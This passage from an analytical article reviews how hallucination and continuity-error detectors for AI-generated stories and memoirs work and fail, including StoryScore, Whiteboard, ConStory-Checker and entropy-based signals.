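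The third detector was MIRAGE, which is unrelated to the similarly named video system. According to Argese and colleagues, it rewrites a passage several times and treats an idea as hallucinated if it changes or disappears between versions. It consistently flagged metaphors and plain-language explanations. That makes sense if the test works as they describe, because one version might compare a filter to a sieve and the next to a doorman, and both comparisons could be accurate.

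*MIRAGE* (Vendeville, Ermakova and colleagues, 2025), however, describes a software library that re-implements four existing metrics, FactCC, QAGS, FEQA and FactAcc, and its abstract doesn't mention rewriting. QAGS, for example, uses questions about a summary and its source to detect inconsistencies. The EURECOM result may therefore be a valid warning about rewriting tests but not about the library, and someone would have to rerun the comparison to find out.

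Argese and colleagues also tried two LLM judges, language models prompted to assess the story. They gave each judge the full paper and the story, and asked it to report whether the story was faithful and list any invented names and wrong numbers. The first judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, missed some invented affiliations and in several cases reported a name as hallucinated when it appeared in the paper.

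The second judge, GPT-5.1, came closer to human opinion but was too strict. It flagged harmless additions because the paper didn't mention them. If a paper describes a sensor for detecting falls and the story adds that it could help someone who lives alone, a judge this strict may call that a hallucination. The problem may come as much from the instructions as from the model, since asking only about faithfulness to a document doesn't tell the judge to allow harmless additions. Both judges are now old models, and a newer one with clearer instructions might do better.

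The last detector combined parts of the others. It picked out capitalised words, acronyms and numbers from the story, retrieved passages from the paper and checked how well they matched. Argese and colleagues call this approach balanced, but its thresholds were unstable and its reliability was mixed.

All of these findings come from the researchers' manual inspection of the output, which establishes that each kind of failure happens. The study reports no precision or recall for any of the six detectors, so an editor can't use it to estimate how many metaphors GPT-5.1 would wrongly flag in a typical story or how many invented affiliations the Qwen judge would miss.

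### Why no threshold works

In one of the study's examples, a detector flagged an analogy in a story about HERMES, a system for analysing medical images, although the analogy was a legitimate way to explain the system. In another, an error involving "flash memory" went unnoticed. Entity matching could not have caught that error, because flash memory is neither a person nor an organisation.

Many detectors score each sentence by how closely it matches the source and flag any that fall below a threshold. For example, a paper might report that a vaccine's protection fell by half in six months. One story says that the protection "faded like a summer tan", which is a fair description, and another says that it fell by half in six weeks, which is false. A program that compares wording or topic might score the false sentence 0.9 and the metaphor 0.4, because the false sentence repeats almost all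 of the paper's wording and the metaphor repeats hardly any. Any threshold low enough to accept the metaphor would then also accept the false sentence.

This may partly explain why the hybrid detector had no stable threshold, though Argese and colleagues didn't test this. A strict detector does little harm on a medical summary, which contains few metaphors it could wrongly flag. On a story, it produces so many false alarms that an editor may start to ignore it, while a lenient detector misses the plausible inventions that are hardest to notice by eye.

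### StoryScore and the price of an invented name

Argese and colleagues chose entity matching for their overall measure, StoryScore, because it gave the most stable signal. Its hallucination component is

$$\text{NoHallucination} = 1 - \frac{|\text{people and organisations absent from the paper}|}{|\text{people and organisations in the story}|}$$

If a story names eight people and organisations and two of them don't appear in the paper, it scores $1 - 2/8 = 0.75$.

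The formula doesn't measure what the story says about the people it names. Suppose the model adds, "The lead researcher lay awake, afraid that the whole result was a mistake." The sentence contains no name, so the score stays at 0.75. If the model instead uses the researcher's real name, and the story hasn't already named her, the score rises to $1 - 2/9$, or about 0.78. The formula therefore rewards grounded drift, since an invented thought scores better when the model attaches it to a real person.

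The score also penalises permitted invention. A writer who introduces a fictional nurse called Maria to explain a hospital device loses points, just as they would for inventing a co-author. A story with no names has no defined score, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

StoryScore combines this component with five others. The table shows their weights and the story system's average results before and after fine-tuning (further training on example stories).

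| Component | Weight | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context recall | 0.3 | Share of the paper's vocabulary that the story uses | 0.390 | 0.472 |
| BERTScore | 0.2 | Similarity in meaning to the paper | 0.780 | 0.815 |
| Prompt cleanliness | 0.2 | Absence of instructions copied from the prompt | 0.011 | 1.000 |
| Title coverage | 0.1 | Match between section titles and the outline | 0.990 | 0.998 |
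| No redundancy | 0.1 | Absence of repeated three-word phrases | 0.893 | 0.903 |
| No hallucination | 0.1 | The entity formula | 0.957 | 0.925 |
| StoryScore | | Weighted total | 0.560 | 0.787 |

The fine-tuned system's total StoryScore was 0.227 higher than the untrained system's. About 0.198 of that gain came from prompt cleanliness, because the fine-tuned system stopped copying its instructions into the stories. The hallucination component got slightly worse. That component has a weight of only 0.1, so even a story in which every name is invented loses just 0.1 from its total. A high StoryScore is therefore weak evidence that a story is faithful to the paper.

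Context recall, the largest component, counts how many of the paper's distinct words the story uses, so it favours technical vocabulary over plain language. Argese and colleagues acknowledge that it may penalise heavy simplification, which is the purpose of a story for non-experts.

They report that changes in StoryScore agreed with their own judgment of the stories. But they had adjusted its weights by hand to match such judgments, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation. They recommend the measure for comparing stories and call for a new definition of hallucination that separates acceptable abstraction from factual distortion.

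### Giving permitted invention its own label

Some recent work adds a category between correct and hallucinated. The prompts for an LLM judge in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) use three labels, "No Hallucination", "Possible Hallucination" and "Definite Hallucination". In one version of the prompt, a plausible invented term counts as a possible hallucination unless it contradicts known facts or what a human author wrote at the same point. In another version, odd or unexpected story events don't count as hallucinations at all if they are creatively reasonable.

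The older worker in the cotton mill would probably get the middle label, "possible hallucination," under one prompt and pass under the other. Neither answer is wrong, because the prompts suit different kinds of text. For a family history, the label is close to "unverified," and the granddaughter can use it to decide what to ask her relatives about. But both prompts rely on plausibility, and the details a model invents are usually plausible.

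A more thorough approach is to state in advance what the model may invent. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark called Whiteboard. Each prompt in its fiction task lists facts, a few firm constraints, and the permitted people and things. The model may add sensory detail, dialogue and small actions. A program then scores each response twice, once for new ideas that stay within these limits and once for unsupported content. The program combines many small automatic checks, some of which compare the meanings of phrases numerically, and doesn't use an LLM judge.

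In a prompt called "The Broken Compass", visitors have to leave a building calmly while the lights flicker. The fact list includes raised cracks in the marble floor and a character, Priya, who remembers left and right by touch. In one response, Priya feels the cracks and uses them as a map to the exit. This idea isn't on the list, but it depends only on facts that are. The response got a top score for imagination and had no unsupported detail.

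In the prompt "The Fog Market", a lost pouch of coins must return to its owner. The facts provided are that Otto can identify coins by weight and that fog hides the stall signs. In one response, Otto recognises the coins as those used at Sima's spice stall, and Sima says the pouch belongs to a regular customer who always buys cumin. The program flagged both claims because a coin's weight doesn't identify a stall and no fact connects Sima with the owner.

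The customer who buys cumin would be a pleasant detail in an ordinary short story, but is an error here because the prompt ruled out that solution. Sima's remark is also dialogue, which the prompt allowed, so permission to invent dialogue evidently doesn't cover everything a character says. A publisher who let a ghostwriting model reconstruct conversations would need the same restriction, or the model could have an aunt announce a marriage that never took place. Tang and colleagues don't list thoughts among the permitted additions, so it is unclear whether an invented fear or memory would count as an error.

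The limits can be hard to apply even in a tiny imaginary world. In another task, footsteps leave faint glowing marks that last one minute, and there is no other magic. One response proposed security systems that detect the glow, and the program gave it the highest rule-violation score. That score is debatable, because an ordinary camera can detect visible light.

Tang and colleagues gave the same 80 prompts to 79 models, and two people rated the responses. The program's scores for single responses correlated with the average human ratings at 0.72 for imagination and 0.69 for unsupported content, where 1 would mean the same ranking. The annotators judged only about a fifth of the unsupported content to be permitted, and this share hardly varied between kinds of content. People seem willing to enforce a prompt's limits when those limits are clear.

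The study also found that models with higher scores for grounded storytelling added fewer unsupported details, with a correlation of −0.60. Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination is an antidote to hallucination, contrary to the view that the two share a source. The human ratings support this much more weakly. Across all tasks, they showed a correlation of only −0.14 between imagination and unsupported content, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.11, so there may be no relationship. The study is more useful for showing that a program can score imagination and hallucination separately when someone has written down the facts and what the story may add.

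### Marking invented passages

For a memoir, a model would help most by marking its own inventions as it writes. No published method appears to do this for creative text. The closest is a feature of Claimify that puts square brackets around information it has inferred from the context. For example, if the question is about celebrities' views on the Middle East and the sentence is "John has called for peace", Claimify may return "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Metropolitansky and Larson point out that the brackets mark the less reliable parts of a claim for readers.

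The granddaughter's chapter could use the same brackets to mark details that aren't in her notes. If the notes mention only the job and the year, a draft might read, "In 1931 she started work at the mill [and an older worker showed her how to tie back her hair]." She could then confirm the bracketed part, delete it, or keep it and publish the chapter as a story. Brackets would work equally well for invented thoughts, which an editor may miss because they often contain no name or date.

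Marking the invented details correctly with brackets is difficult. A model produces supplied and invented details in the same way, so it would have to compare its draft with the notes, or a second program would have to check the draft claim by claim. Invented details that a sentence presupposes would be easy to miss. In "She [never forgot] the older worker's kindness", the brackets mark the memory as invented, but the older worker, who is also invented, still looks like a fact.

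Marks that a system adds to its own text, such as citations, may not show which sentences are supported. In 2023, PerplexityAI attached citations to the biographies it generated, and Min and colleagues compared those citations with their own checks of the text. Citations appeared on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones, so they did not help a reader tell the two apart.

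## Checking a long story for contradictions

A novel about invented people has no source document, so a checking program can only compare parts of the novel with each other. It looks for statements that cannot all be true in the story. For example, a character might lose an arm in chapter three and raise both hands in chapter nine. Ahuja and colleagues measured how well language models find these contradictions in short stories. Li and colleagues used a model to count them in much longer stories that other models had written.

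### What a continuity error is

Ahuja and colleagues start from Lewis's account of truth in fiction. They treat a story $f$ as a set $\mathcal{F}$ of propositions that are true in its world. A proposition $\phi_e$ in that set is a continuity error if

$$\text{isTrue}(f, \mathcal{F} \setminus \{\phi_e\}) \implies \text{isTrue}(f, \neg\phi_e)$$

Here $\mathcal{F} \setminus \{\phi_e\}$ means everything in the story except the proposition being tested, and $\neg\phi_e$ means that proposition is false. So a statement is a continuity error if the rest of the story implies it is false. The rest of the novel implies that the character has one arm by chapter nine, so "he raised both hands" is an error.

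The formula does not determine which statement to correct. If an editor sets aside the amputation instead, the two hands in chapter nine imply that it never happened, so the amputation also counts as an error. The editor has to decide which statement to keep for the plot to work.

Many contradictions also depend on something the story never states. In *Citizen Kane*, the other characters' knowledge of Kane's dying word is a plot hole only because nobody can hear what a person says when alone, and the film doesn't need to explain that. Ahuja and colleagues therefore give a second version of the definition, which adds the reader's beliefs about the real world wherever Lewis's comparison of possible worlds implies that they also hold in the story.

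Other kinds of plot hole fall outside the definition. In *Titanic*, Jack mentions fishing in a lake that did not exist until five years after the ship sank, but a checker could only catch that by knowing about the real lake. Storylines that the writer drops are also excluded, because they don't contradict anything. Ahuja and colleagues count out-of-character behaviour and events that are impossible in the story's world, because both conflict with something the story has established.

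### Negating a fact from the first act

To test models on this definition, Ahuja and colleagues needed stories with known errors. They created new errors in old stories, because models may have been trained on online discussions of famous plot holes. They used GPT-4o for most of the work and GPT-4-turbo for the rewriting.

A model divides the story into three acts and lists the facts established in the first. It rates how much each fact matters to the later acts on a four-point scale, and the program keeps only facts with one of the two middle ratings. Negating a trivial fact would change nothing later on, and negating a central one would turn the story into nonsense. Once the model has rewritten the story with the chosen fact $\phi$ negated, the altered version consists of the original first act and the rewritten second and third:

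$$f^{\text{patch}} = A_1 \cdot A_2^{\neg\phi} \cdot A_3^{\neg\phi}$$

One of the stories opens with refugees walking along a road on "a late October afternoon". In the altered version, some of them later plod through "the morning mist" under "blooming branches". Each phrase suits a country road, so a reader has to remember the opening to notice that the season and the time of day have changed.

Not every rewrite produces a contradiction, because the new lines may still be compatible with the old fact. Stories went to human reviewers only if a model checking the changed lines found a contradiction in at least four of five attempts.

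### Scores on short and longer stories

Besides the short stories that the English students read, Ahuja and colleagues tested models on a second collection of 97 altered and 103 original fairy tales, each 1,200 to 4,000 words long. The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether a story contained an error, and its score on the full task, which also requires finding the conflicting sentences.

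| Reader | Short, error or not | Short, full task | Longer, error or not | Longer, full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with verifier | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning in steps | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
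| o3-mini, high effort | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| English students | 0.76 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| Always answering "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The verifier is a second prompt that checks each reported error. If it rejects the report, the detector runs again. With the verifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students on the full task. Smaller models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-32B, did little better than guessing on the short stories.

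On the longer stories, o1 had the best score on the full task, 0.53. Always answering "no error" would score 0.51, a difference of four stories in a set of 200. Even a 4,000-word story is much shorter than a novel.

On the short stories, o1 reported an error in only 42% of the altered stories, but 96% of its reports were correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 83% of the altered stories, and 73% of its reports were correct. An editor who can check every report might prefer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while one with a long manuscript and little time might prefer o1.

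More reasoning did not reliably help. When Ahuja and colleagues raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of altered short stories it caught rose from 17% to 57%. But it also flagged many more stories without contradictions, and in faulty stories it often pointed to the wrong sentences, so its score on the full task fell from 0.52 to 0.47.

Many false alarms came from misreading the plot. Models reported an error when a character was bluffing, or when the models had miscounted the surviving characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a contradiction in one story because a character says he will "not try any suit more than once" and then tries on several different suits. A simpler program that compared every pair of sentences flagged nearly every story and scored 0.04 on the full task. "The king was alive" and "the king was dead" look contradictory as a pair, but most stories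 that contain both also describe his death.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which trains models on the yes-or-no version of the test, still cites 53% for Qwen2.5-32B and 63% for o3-mini as the results to improve on. No scores for 2026 models appear to have been published, so it is unclear whether those models would still fail on longer stories.

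### Errors in summaries and modern retellings

Ahuja and colleagues also asked several models to summarise 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each, then ran their best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the verifier, on the originals and the summaries. The detector reported an error in 31% of the originals and in 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate among the models. They describe this as a 50% increase, although the rounded figures give a relative increase of 45%.

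Reported errors increased more in retellings set in modern times. The detector reported errors in 14% of the originals, 27% of the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best model, and 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini, the worst.

Most of the contradictions reported in the originals were probably false alarms. The detector's precision and recall on the test collections imply that it wrongly flags about 15% of unaltered short stories and 31% of unaltered longer ones, almost exactly the rates at which it flagged the originals here. It raises fewer false alarms on shorter texts, so the real increase in the summaries may be larger than reported. But it may also wrongly flag compressed or modernised prose more often than traditional fairy tales, and the study does not measure this.

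Some of the errors were certainly real. In one fairy tale, a dragon's brothers wake him partway through a year-long sleep, and he then chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon chased the prince while asleep. Comparing each claim with the source would miss this contradiction, because the source supports both the sleep and the chase.

The change of setting caused problems in the retellings. A talking horse needs no explanation in a fairy tale, but a story set in a modern city contradicts its setting if a horse speaks to its owner and nobody reacts.

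### How ConStory-Checker works

To measure error rates in longer stories, Li and colleagues gave models 2,000 prompts that asked for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts supplied only a premise, while others supplied an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect. An automated judge called ConStory-Checker, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, then searched the stories for contradictions.

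The checker works in four stages. It first scans the story with a separate prompt for each of five categories of error and extracts suspicious sentences. It then compares these sentences in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, it records the two quotations, the type of error and an explanation. Finally, it compiles these records into a structured report with the position of each quotation, so that a person can look it up.

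The five categories contain 19 narrower types. Li and colleagues illustrate each category with a case that the checker reported.

| Category | What it covers | Reported contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, causes, abandoned plot elements | A box of books has the label "Donations - 1983", but a character places the donation in her middle-school years, in the late 1970s |
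| Characters | Memory, knowledge, skills | A hitchhiker began "a full decade before the millennium turned" but later gives the time as "about six years" |
| World and setting | Rules of the world, social norms, geography | An opera house is a forgotten ruin in one passage and "alive with anticipation" in another |
| Facts and details | Appearance, names, quantities | Dorian has blue eyes, but later he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes" |
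| Narrative and style | Viewpoint, tone, style | A paragraph describes a cabin trembling with a man's grief, then continues with "I stood frozen" |

Dorian's eyes are a clear error, but three of the other examples are doubtful. The hitchhiker's first sentence means he started in about 1990, so "about six years" would be correct if the scene takes place in 1996, but the checker's explanation treats it as a claim that he had been hitchhiking for ten years. The lively opera house appears in a passage that begins "It happened on a night when" and could be a memory from before the building fell into ruin. A first-person narrator can still describe a cabin. The complete stories might show that the checker was right, but Li and colleagues chose these cases as representative.

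### Errors per ten thousand words

A long story has more room for mistakes than a short one, so Li and colleagues divide the number of reported errors by the length. For story $i$ by model $m$, the error density is

$$\text{CED}_{m,i} = \frac{e_{m,i}}{w_{m,i}/10{,}000}$$

where $e_{m,i}$ is the number of errors and $w_{m,i}$ the number of words. A story of 8,000 words with two errors has a density of 2.5. A model's score is the average over all its stories. The table shows some of the 21 systems in the main comparison.

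| System | Errors per 10,000 words | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| DOME | 1.033 | 8,399 | 0.84 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 1,624 | 0.20 |

Li and colleagues published their study in July 2026, but the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the same number of reported errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were more than seven times as long. DOME, which outlines a story and keeps a memory of earlier events, had the most reported errors per story.

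The very high densities at the bottom of the table are partly a result of averaging the densities of individual stories. LongAlign averaged 0.20 errors and 1,624 words per story, or about 1.2 errors per 10,000 words if all its stories are pooled. Its published score is three times as high because a single error in a 500-word story gives that story a density of 20 per 10,000 words. About nine in ten of its stories had fewer than 1,000 words, although the prompts asked for at least 8,000.

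Error counts rose roughly in proportion to length. The correlation was much stronger for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (0.973) than for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.478). Most models also made more errors when they were given only a premise. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp averaged 0.795 errors per 10,000 words on such prompts but 0.325 when it continued an existing opening. Perhaps a model that has to invent every name and date has more details to keep consistent.

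The distance between a fact and its contradiction depended on the type of error. For geography it averaged 31.0% of the story's length, and for calendar dates 29.7%, or about 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. For shifts in viewpoint it was only 4.7%. A program that checks each page against the previous one could therefore catch many viewpoint errors but would miss a town placed on the coast early in the story and in the mountains much later. These averages cover only the contradictions the checker found, so the true averages are longer if it misses distant pairs more often than close ones.

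### The false-alarm problem

The experiment with 1,000 planted errors gives some idea of how far to trust these rates. The checker's precision of 0.884 sounds reassuring, but only 550 of its 622 reports on the 200 stories matched a planted error. The other 72 amount to

$$\frac{622 - 550}{200} = 0.36$$

false alarms per story. In the main study, where nobody had planted any errors, the checker reported between 0.09 and 0.84 errors per story. Fourteen of the 21 systems were below 0.36. If the checker made false alarms at the same rate on ordinary stories, they could account for everything it reported about those 14 systems.

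A checker's precision depends on how many errors the stories contain. The stories with planted errors had five each, so correct reports greatly outnumbered false ones. If a checker raises the same number of false alarms on stories with almost no errors, most of its reports will be wrong.

The effect on the rates can be estimated. If a story contains $t$ real errors on average, the checker finds a share $r$ of them and also makes $a$ false alarms, then the number of reports is

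$$e = rt + a$$

In the planted-error test, the checker found 55% of the errors ($r = 0.55$). It reported 0.37 errors per story for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If none of those were false alarms, the real rate would be 0.37/0.55, or about 0.67 errors per story. If 0.36 per story were false alarms, the real rate would be about 0.02. The published rate could therefore be well below or far above the real one. Under the same assumptions, DOME's real rate would be between 0.87 and 1.53 errors per story.

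The calculation does not prove that the published rates are mostly noise. GPT-5's stories averaged 0.09 reports each, so the checker cannot have averaged 0.36 false alarms per story on them. Some of the 72 unmatched reports may also have described real errors, either accidental ones or planted ones that the checker paired with a sentence not on the list.

The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable than the rates. GPT-5 and DOME wrote stories of similar length, and false alarms alone are unlikely to explain why one had nine times as many reports as the other. Li and colleagues could settle this by having people review a random sample of the reports on ordinary stories, as Ahuja and colleagues did with theirs.

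### Later runs with other judges

Researchers have since used the same prompts with newer models, and the results vary widely. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study by a different group, kept the original judging procedure but used only 20 prompts. At a target of 3,000 words, GPT-5.4-nano had no reported errors, GPT-5 had 0.31 per 10,000 words and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 1.07.

With so few stories, these scores depend on a handful of reported errors. GPT-5's score of 0.31 corresponds to two errors in 20 stories. The group's system, which checks each scene against a record of the story before continuing, lowered GPT-5's score to 0.07. The paper reports this as a 78% reduction, but the number of reported errors appears to have dropped only from two to one, and the stories were also longer.

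*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used 100 of the prompts and a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For stories of about 10,000 words written in a single pass, it reported 5.4 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Luna's error rate is 48 times GPT-5's in the original study, but OpenAI's newer model is unlikely to be that much worse.

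The judge is a more likely explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored nearly six times as high with this judge as it did in *ConWriter*, though the prompts and lengths also differed. The newer judge may find real errors that o4-mini missed, raise more false alarms, or both. *MUSE* (2026) uses another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 38 prompts. Scores from different judges should not be compared, even when they use the same unit.

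Wan and Chen also found that the original software counts how many of the 19 types of contradiction occur at least once, so a story in which three characters change eye colour gets one error. When they counted each contradiction separately, GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 5.4 to 8.0.

Very long stories are also hard to check because the judge cannot list every contradiction in so much text. When Wan and Chen gave the judge whole stories, the density of reported contradictions fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000, even though the writing had not improved. To avoid this, Wan and Chen placed a marker about 10,000 words before the end. They told the judge to use the whole story as evidence but to report a contradiction only if its later half came after the marker.

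By this measure, a system that passed only a rewritten summary from chapter to chapter did get worse in longer stories. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it produced 6.7 contradictions per 10,000 words in short stories and 9.4 at the end of 100,000-word ones. Wan and Chen's own system keeps a list of each character's current state, past events and unresolved promises, and lets the model look up earlier chapters. It produced 6.8 per 10,000 words in the short stories and 7.2 in the longest. A model loses details each time it rewrites a summary, but a list entry, such as one for a missing arm, stays until something changes it.

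### Twists, lies and jokes

Some contradictions are deliberate. The narrator of a crime novel might say in chapter one that he never met the victim, then admit in the last chapter that they had lunch on the day she died. Li and colleagues' prompt for character errors includes a very similar example, in which a character claims never to have seen a woman he has spent time with, so the checker would report the clue as a lapse of memory. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the checker cannot distinguish surprise endings or delayed information from mistakes.

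The formal definition handles a lying narrator better than the program does. The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains only propositions that are true in the story, so the narrator's lie is excluded and creates no contradiction. But a program starts with sentences, and identifying the lies among them would require understanding the whole plot.

Intentional comedy can also be mistaken for an error. The prompt for style errors includes the example of a solemn funeral at which Bob suddenly slips on a banana peel, but a comic novelist might have intended that change in tone. In another published example of an error, a shy girl stands up and boasts to her class. The story adds that her classmates "were completely surprised", so the author or model evidently knew that the boasting was out of character.

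An experiment by Ahuja and colleagues suggests that models struggle when a story explains an apparent contradiction. They asked GPT-4o to add context to the altered stories so that the contradictions no longer held, and used the results as examples of sound stories. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did much worse on this version than on the original test. The models may have noticed the conflict and ignored the explanation, which is also how a model can mistake a plot twist for a contradiction. But nobody verified that the added context resolved every error, so some of the models' reports may have been correct.

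A writer can reduce these false alarms by telling the checker about the twist. For example, the writer could explain that the narrator lies until chapter 20, so that the checker can set aside his earlier statements and look for contradictions in the rest of the story.

### When a player pushes back

In interactive fiction, a player can try to change the facts during the story. If the narrator has established that the guard has the only key, the player may steal it, break down the door or claim to have had the key all along. The narrator should respond to the claim without making it true.

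*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests story consistency using 100 story worlds built from film synopses. Each world has a ledger of facts and a list of commitments, which include rules that must hold for part of the story, events that must happen in order and goals the player must reach. One model narrates while another plays a character and tries to rush or derail the plot, using only what that character could know.

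After each turn, a third model compares the narrator's reply with the ledger, the commitments and the player's action. If it finds a conflict, it checks again, and a confirmed conflict ends the game. Otherwise, it adds any new facts to the ledger and marks outdated ones as no longer true, so a closed door that is later open doesn't count as an error if the narrator described someone opening it. The game can continue for up to 100 turns.

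GPT-5.2 did best of the six models, which included Kimi-K2.5, Grok-4.1-Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 42% of its games reached 20 turns without a conflict. Depending on the model, 40% to 68% of games ended because the narrator contradicted an established fact. According to a note posted with *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, fewer than ten games reached every goal without a conflict.

These results are less bad than they look, because a game ends at its first conflict and small risks add up over many turns. If the risk were the same on every turn, 42% of games lasting 20 turns without a conflict would mean that about 96% of replies were free of conflict. The player was also trying to cause problems, which most readers of interactive fiction do only some of the time.

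Even a low rate of false alarms would lower every model's score. If the checking model wrongly confirmed a conflict on 1% of turns, it would end 18% of faultless games within 20 turns. The second check should make such mistakes rarer.

### Inventions that fit

A perfect contradiction checker would still accept the older worker in the granddaughter's chapter, because nothing else in the chapter contradicts her existence. That is the correct result for a novel, but in a memoir or biography it shows only that the invented detail is consistent with the other sentences, some of which may also be invented.

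Keeping a ledger can even make an invented detail harder to remove. In Ma and colleagues' test, once the narrator mentions a new person without contradicting anything, that person becomes an established fact, and later replies have to be consistent with it. A system that wrote the grandmother's life in the same way would carry the older worker from chapter to chapter.

Li and colleagues' checker treats the earlier of two conflicting statements as the fact and the later one as the contradiction. Suppose that in chapter four the granddaughter finds and quotes a letter in which her grandmother says nobody at the mill spoke to her on her first day. The checker would correctly report a contradiction, but it would list the invented worker as the fact and the letter as the error.

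## Signals from the model that wrote the text

A checking program can do little about an invented detail if the book has no source and the detail contradicts nothing else in it. Some researchers instead look for signs of invention in the model that wrote the book, which calculated probabilities and many other numbers for every word. They measure how widely the model spread probability among the possible words at each point, whether it gives the same answer when asked again, or whether its internal calculations follow a pattern typical of made-up names and dates.

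### Entropy at each word

Entropy measures how widely a model's probability is spread over the possible next tokens. If the model gives $K$ candidate tokens the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the entropy at that point is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy, measured in bits, is zero if one token has all the probability, 1 if two tokens are equally likely and 2 if four are. In the granddaughter's chapter, it would be close to zero after "showed her how to tie back her", because almost any model would continue with "hair". It would be much higher after "The older worker's name was", because many names would fit.

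In their study of long stories, Li and colleagues compared the average entropy of passages containing errors with the average for the whole text, using two Qwen3 models. An appendix adds two related measures: the average probability of the chosen tokens, and perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model was choosing between.

| Model and measure | Whole text | Passages with errors | Difference |
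|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, entropy in bits | 1.1438 | 1.2814 | +12.03% |
| Qwen3-30B, token probability | 0.6895 | 0.6522 | −5.41% |
| Qwen3-30B, perplexity | 1.8875 | 1.9354 | +2.54% |
| Qwen3-4B, entropy in bits | 1.0734 | 1.2799 | +19.24% |
| Qwen3-4B, token probability | 0.7097 | 0.6530 | −7.99% |
| Qwen3-4B, perplexity | 1.8566 | 1.9596 | +5.55% |

All three measures suggest that the models were less certain when they made errors. The measures come from the same probabilities, though, so the two extra ones add little independent support.

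### Why a higher average is not a detector

Li and colleagues call entropy an "actionable early-warning signal" and suggest that a writing system should check its work whenever entropy passes a threshold. They don't propose a threshold value or report how many errors it would catch. They also don't report how much entropy varies between passages, which determines whether a threshold could work.

Suppose the entropy of individual sentences follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, a figure made up for illustration. The larger model's averages differ by only 0.14 bits, so a sentence with an error would have higher entropy than a sound one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A threshold that flagged 10% of the sound sentences would catch about 16% of the errors.

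The automated checker reported about two errors per 10,000 words, or roughly 500 sentences, for this model. An editor using the threshold would therefore read about 150 falsely flagged sentences for each real error. The method would work better if entropy varied less between sentences.

The comparison with the whole text may also exaggerate the signal. Many contradictions involve names, dates or quantities, where several words could fit even in a sentence without a contradiction, while the rest of a story contains many predictable words such as "the" and "of". A fairer test would compare contradictory names and dates with correct ones.

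In creative writing, free choices also raise entropy. When a story first mentions the colour of Dorian's eyes, blue, green and brown may all be good choices, and a model that spreads its probability over them is working well. When the story mentions the colour again, only the one already given is correct, so high entropy there would be a useful warning. But a program that uses only entropy can't distinguish the first mention from the second without a record of what the story has already established.

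Low entropy can be just as misleading in a memoir. The older worker's gesture is predictable once the sentence has begun, so a model might write it with low entropy even though nobody said it happened.

### Sampling the same thought ten times

Token entropy treats "she was afraid" and "she felt fear" as different outputs although they mean the same thing. In 2023, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy to solve this problem. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. In a simple version, if $q_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$, then

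$$SE = -\sum_j q_j \ln q_j$$

This formula uses the natural logarithm, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Asking a model the same question several times and comparing its answers suits factual questions with one short answer. A model that has learned the capital of a country will usually repeat it, while a model that is guessing may name several cities. We can't learn much about an invented thought from whether the model repeats or changes it.

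Suppose a novelist asks a model ten times what a fictional founder is thinking on the night before her launch, and gets ten different thoughts. Each group contains one tenth of the answers, so

$$SE = -10 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1 = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$$

This is the highest possible score for ten samples. A hallucination detector would treat it as a strong warning, but the novelist can use any of the ten thoughts.

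Now suppose a biographer asks the same question about a real founder and mentions that her father's shop failed. Nine answers say she was thinking about the shop, and one says she was worried about the servers:

$$SE = -(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

The nine answers agree because the prompt mentioned the shop and because founders in stories tend to think about their fathers. The real founder may have slept well, so the low score is less reassuring here than it would normally be.

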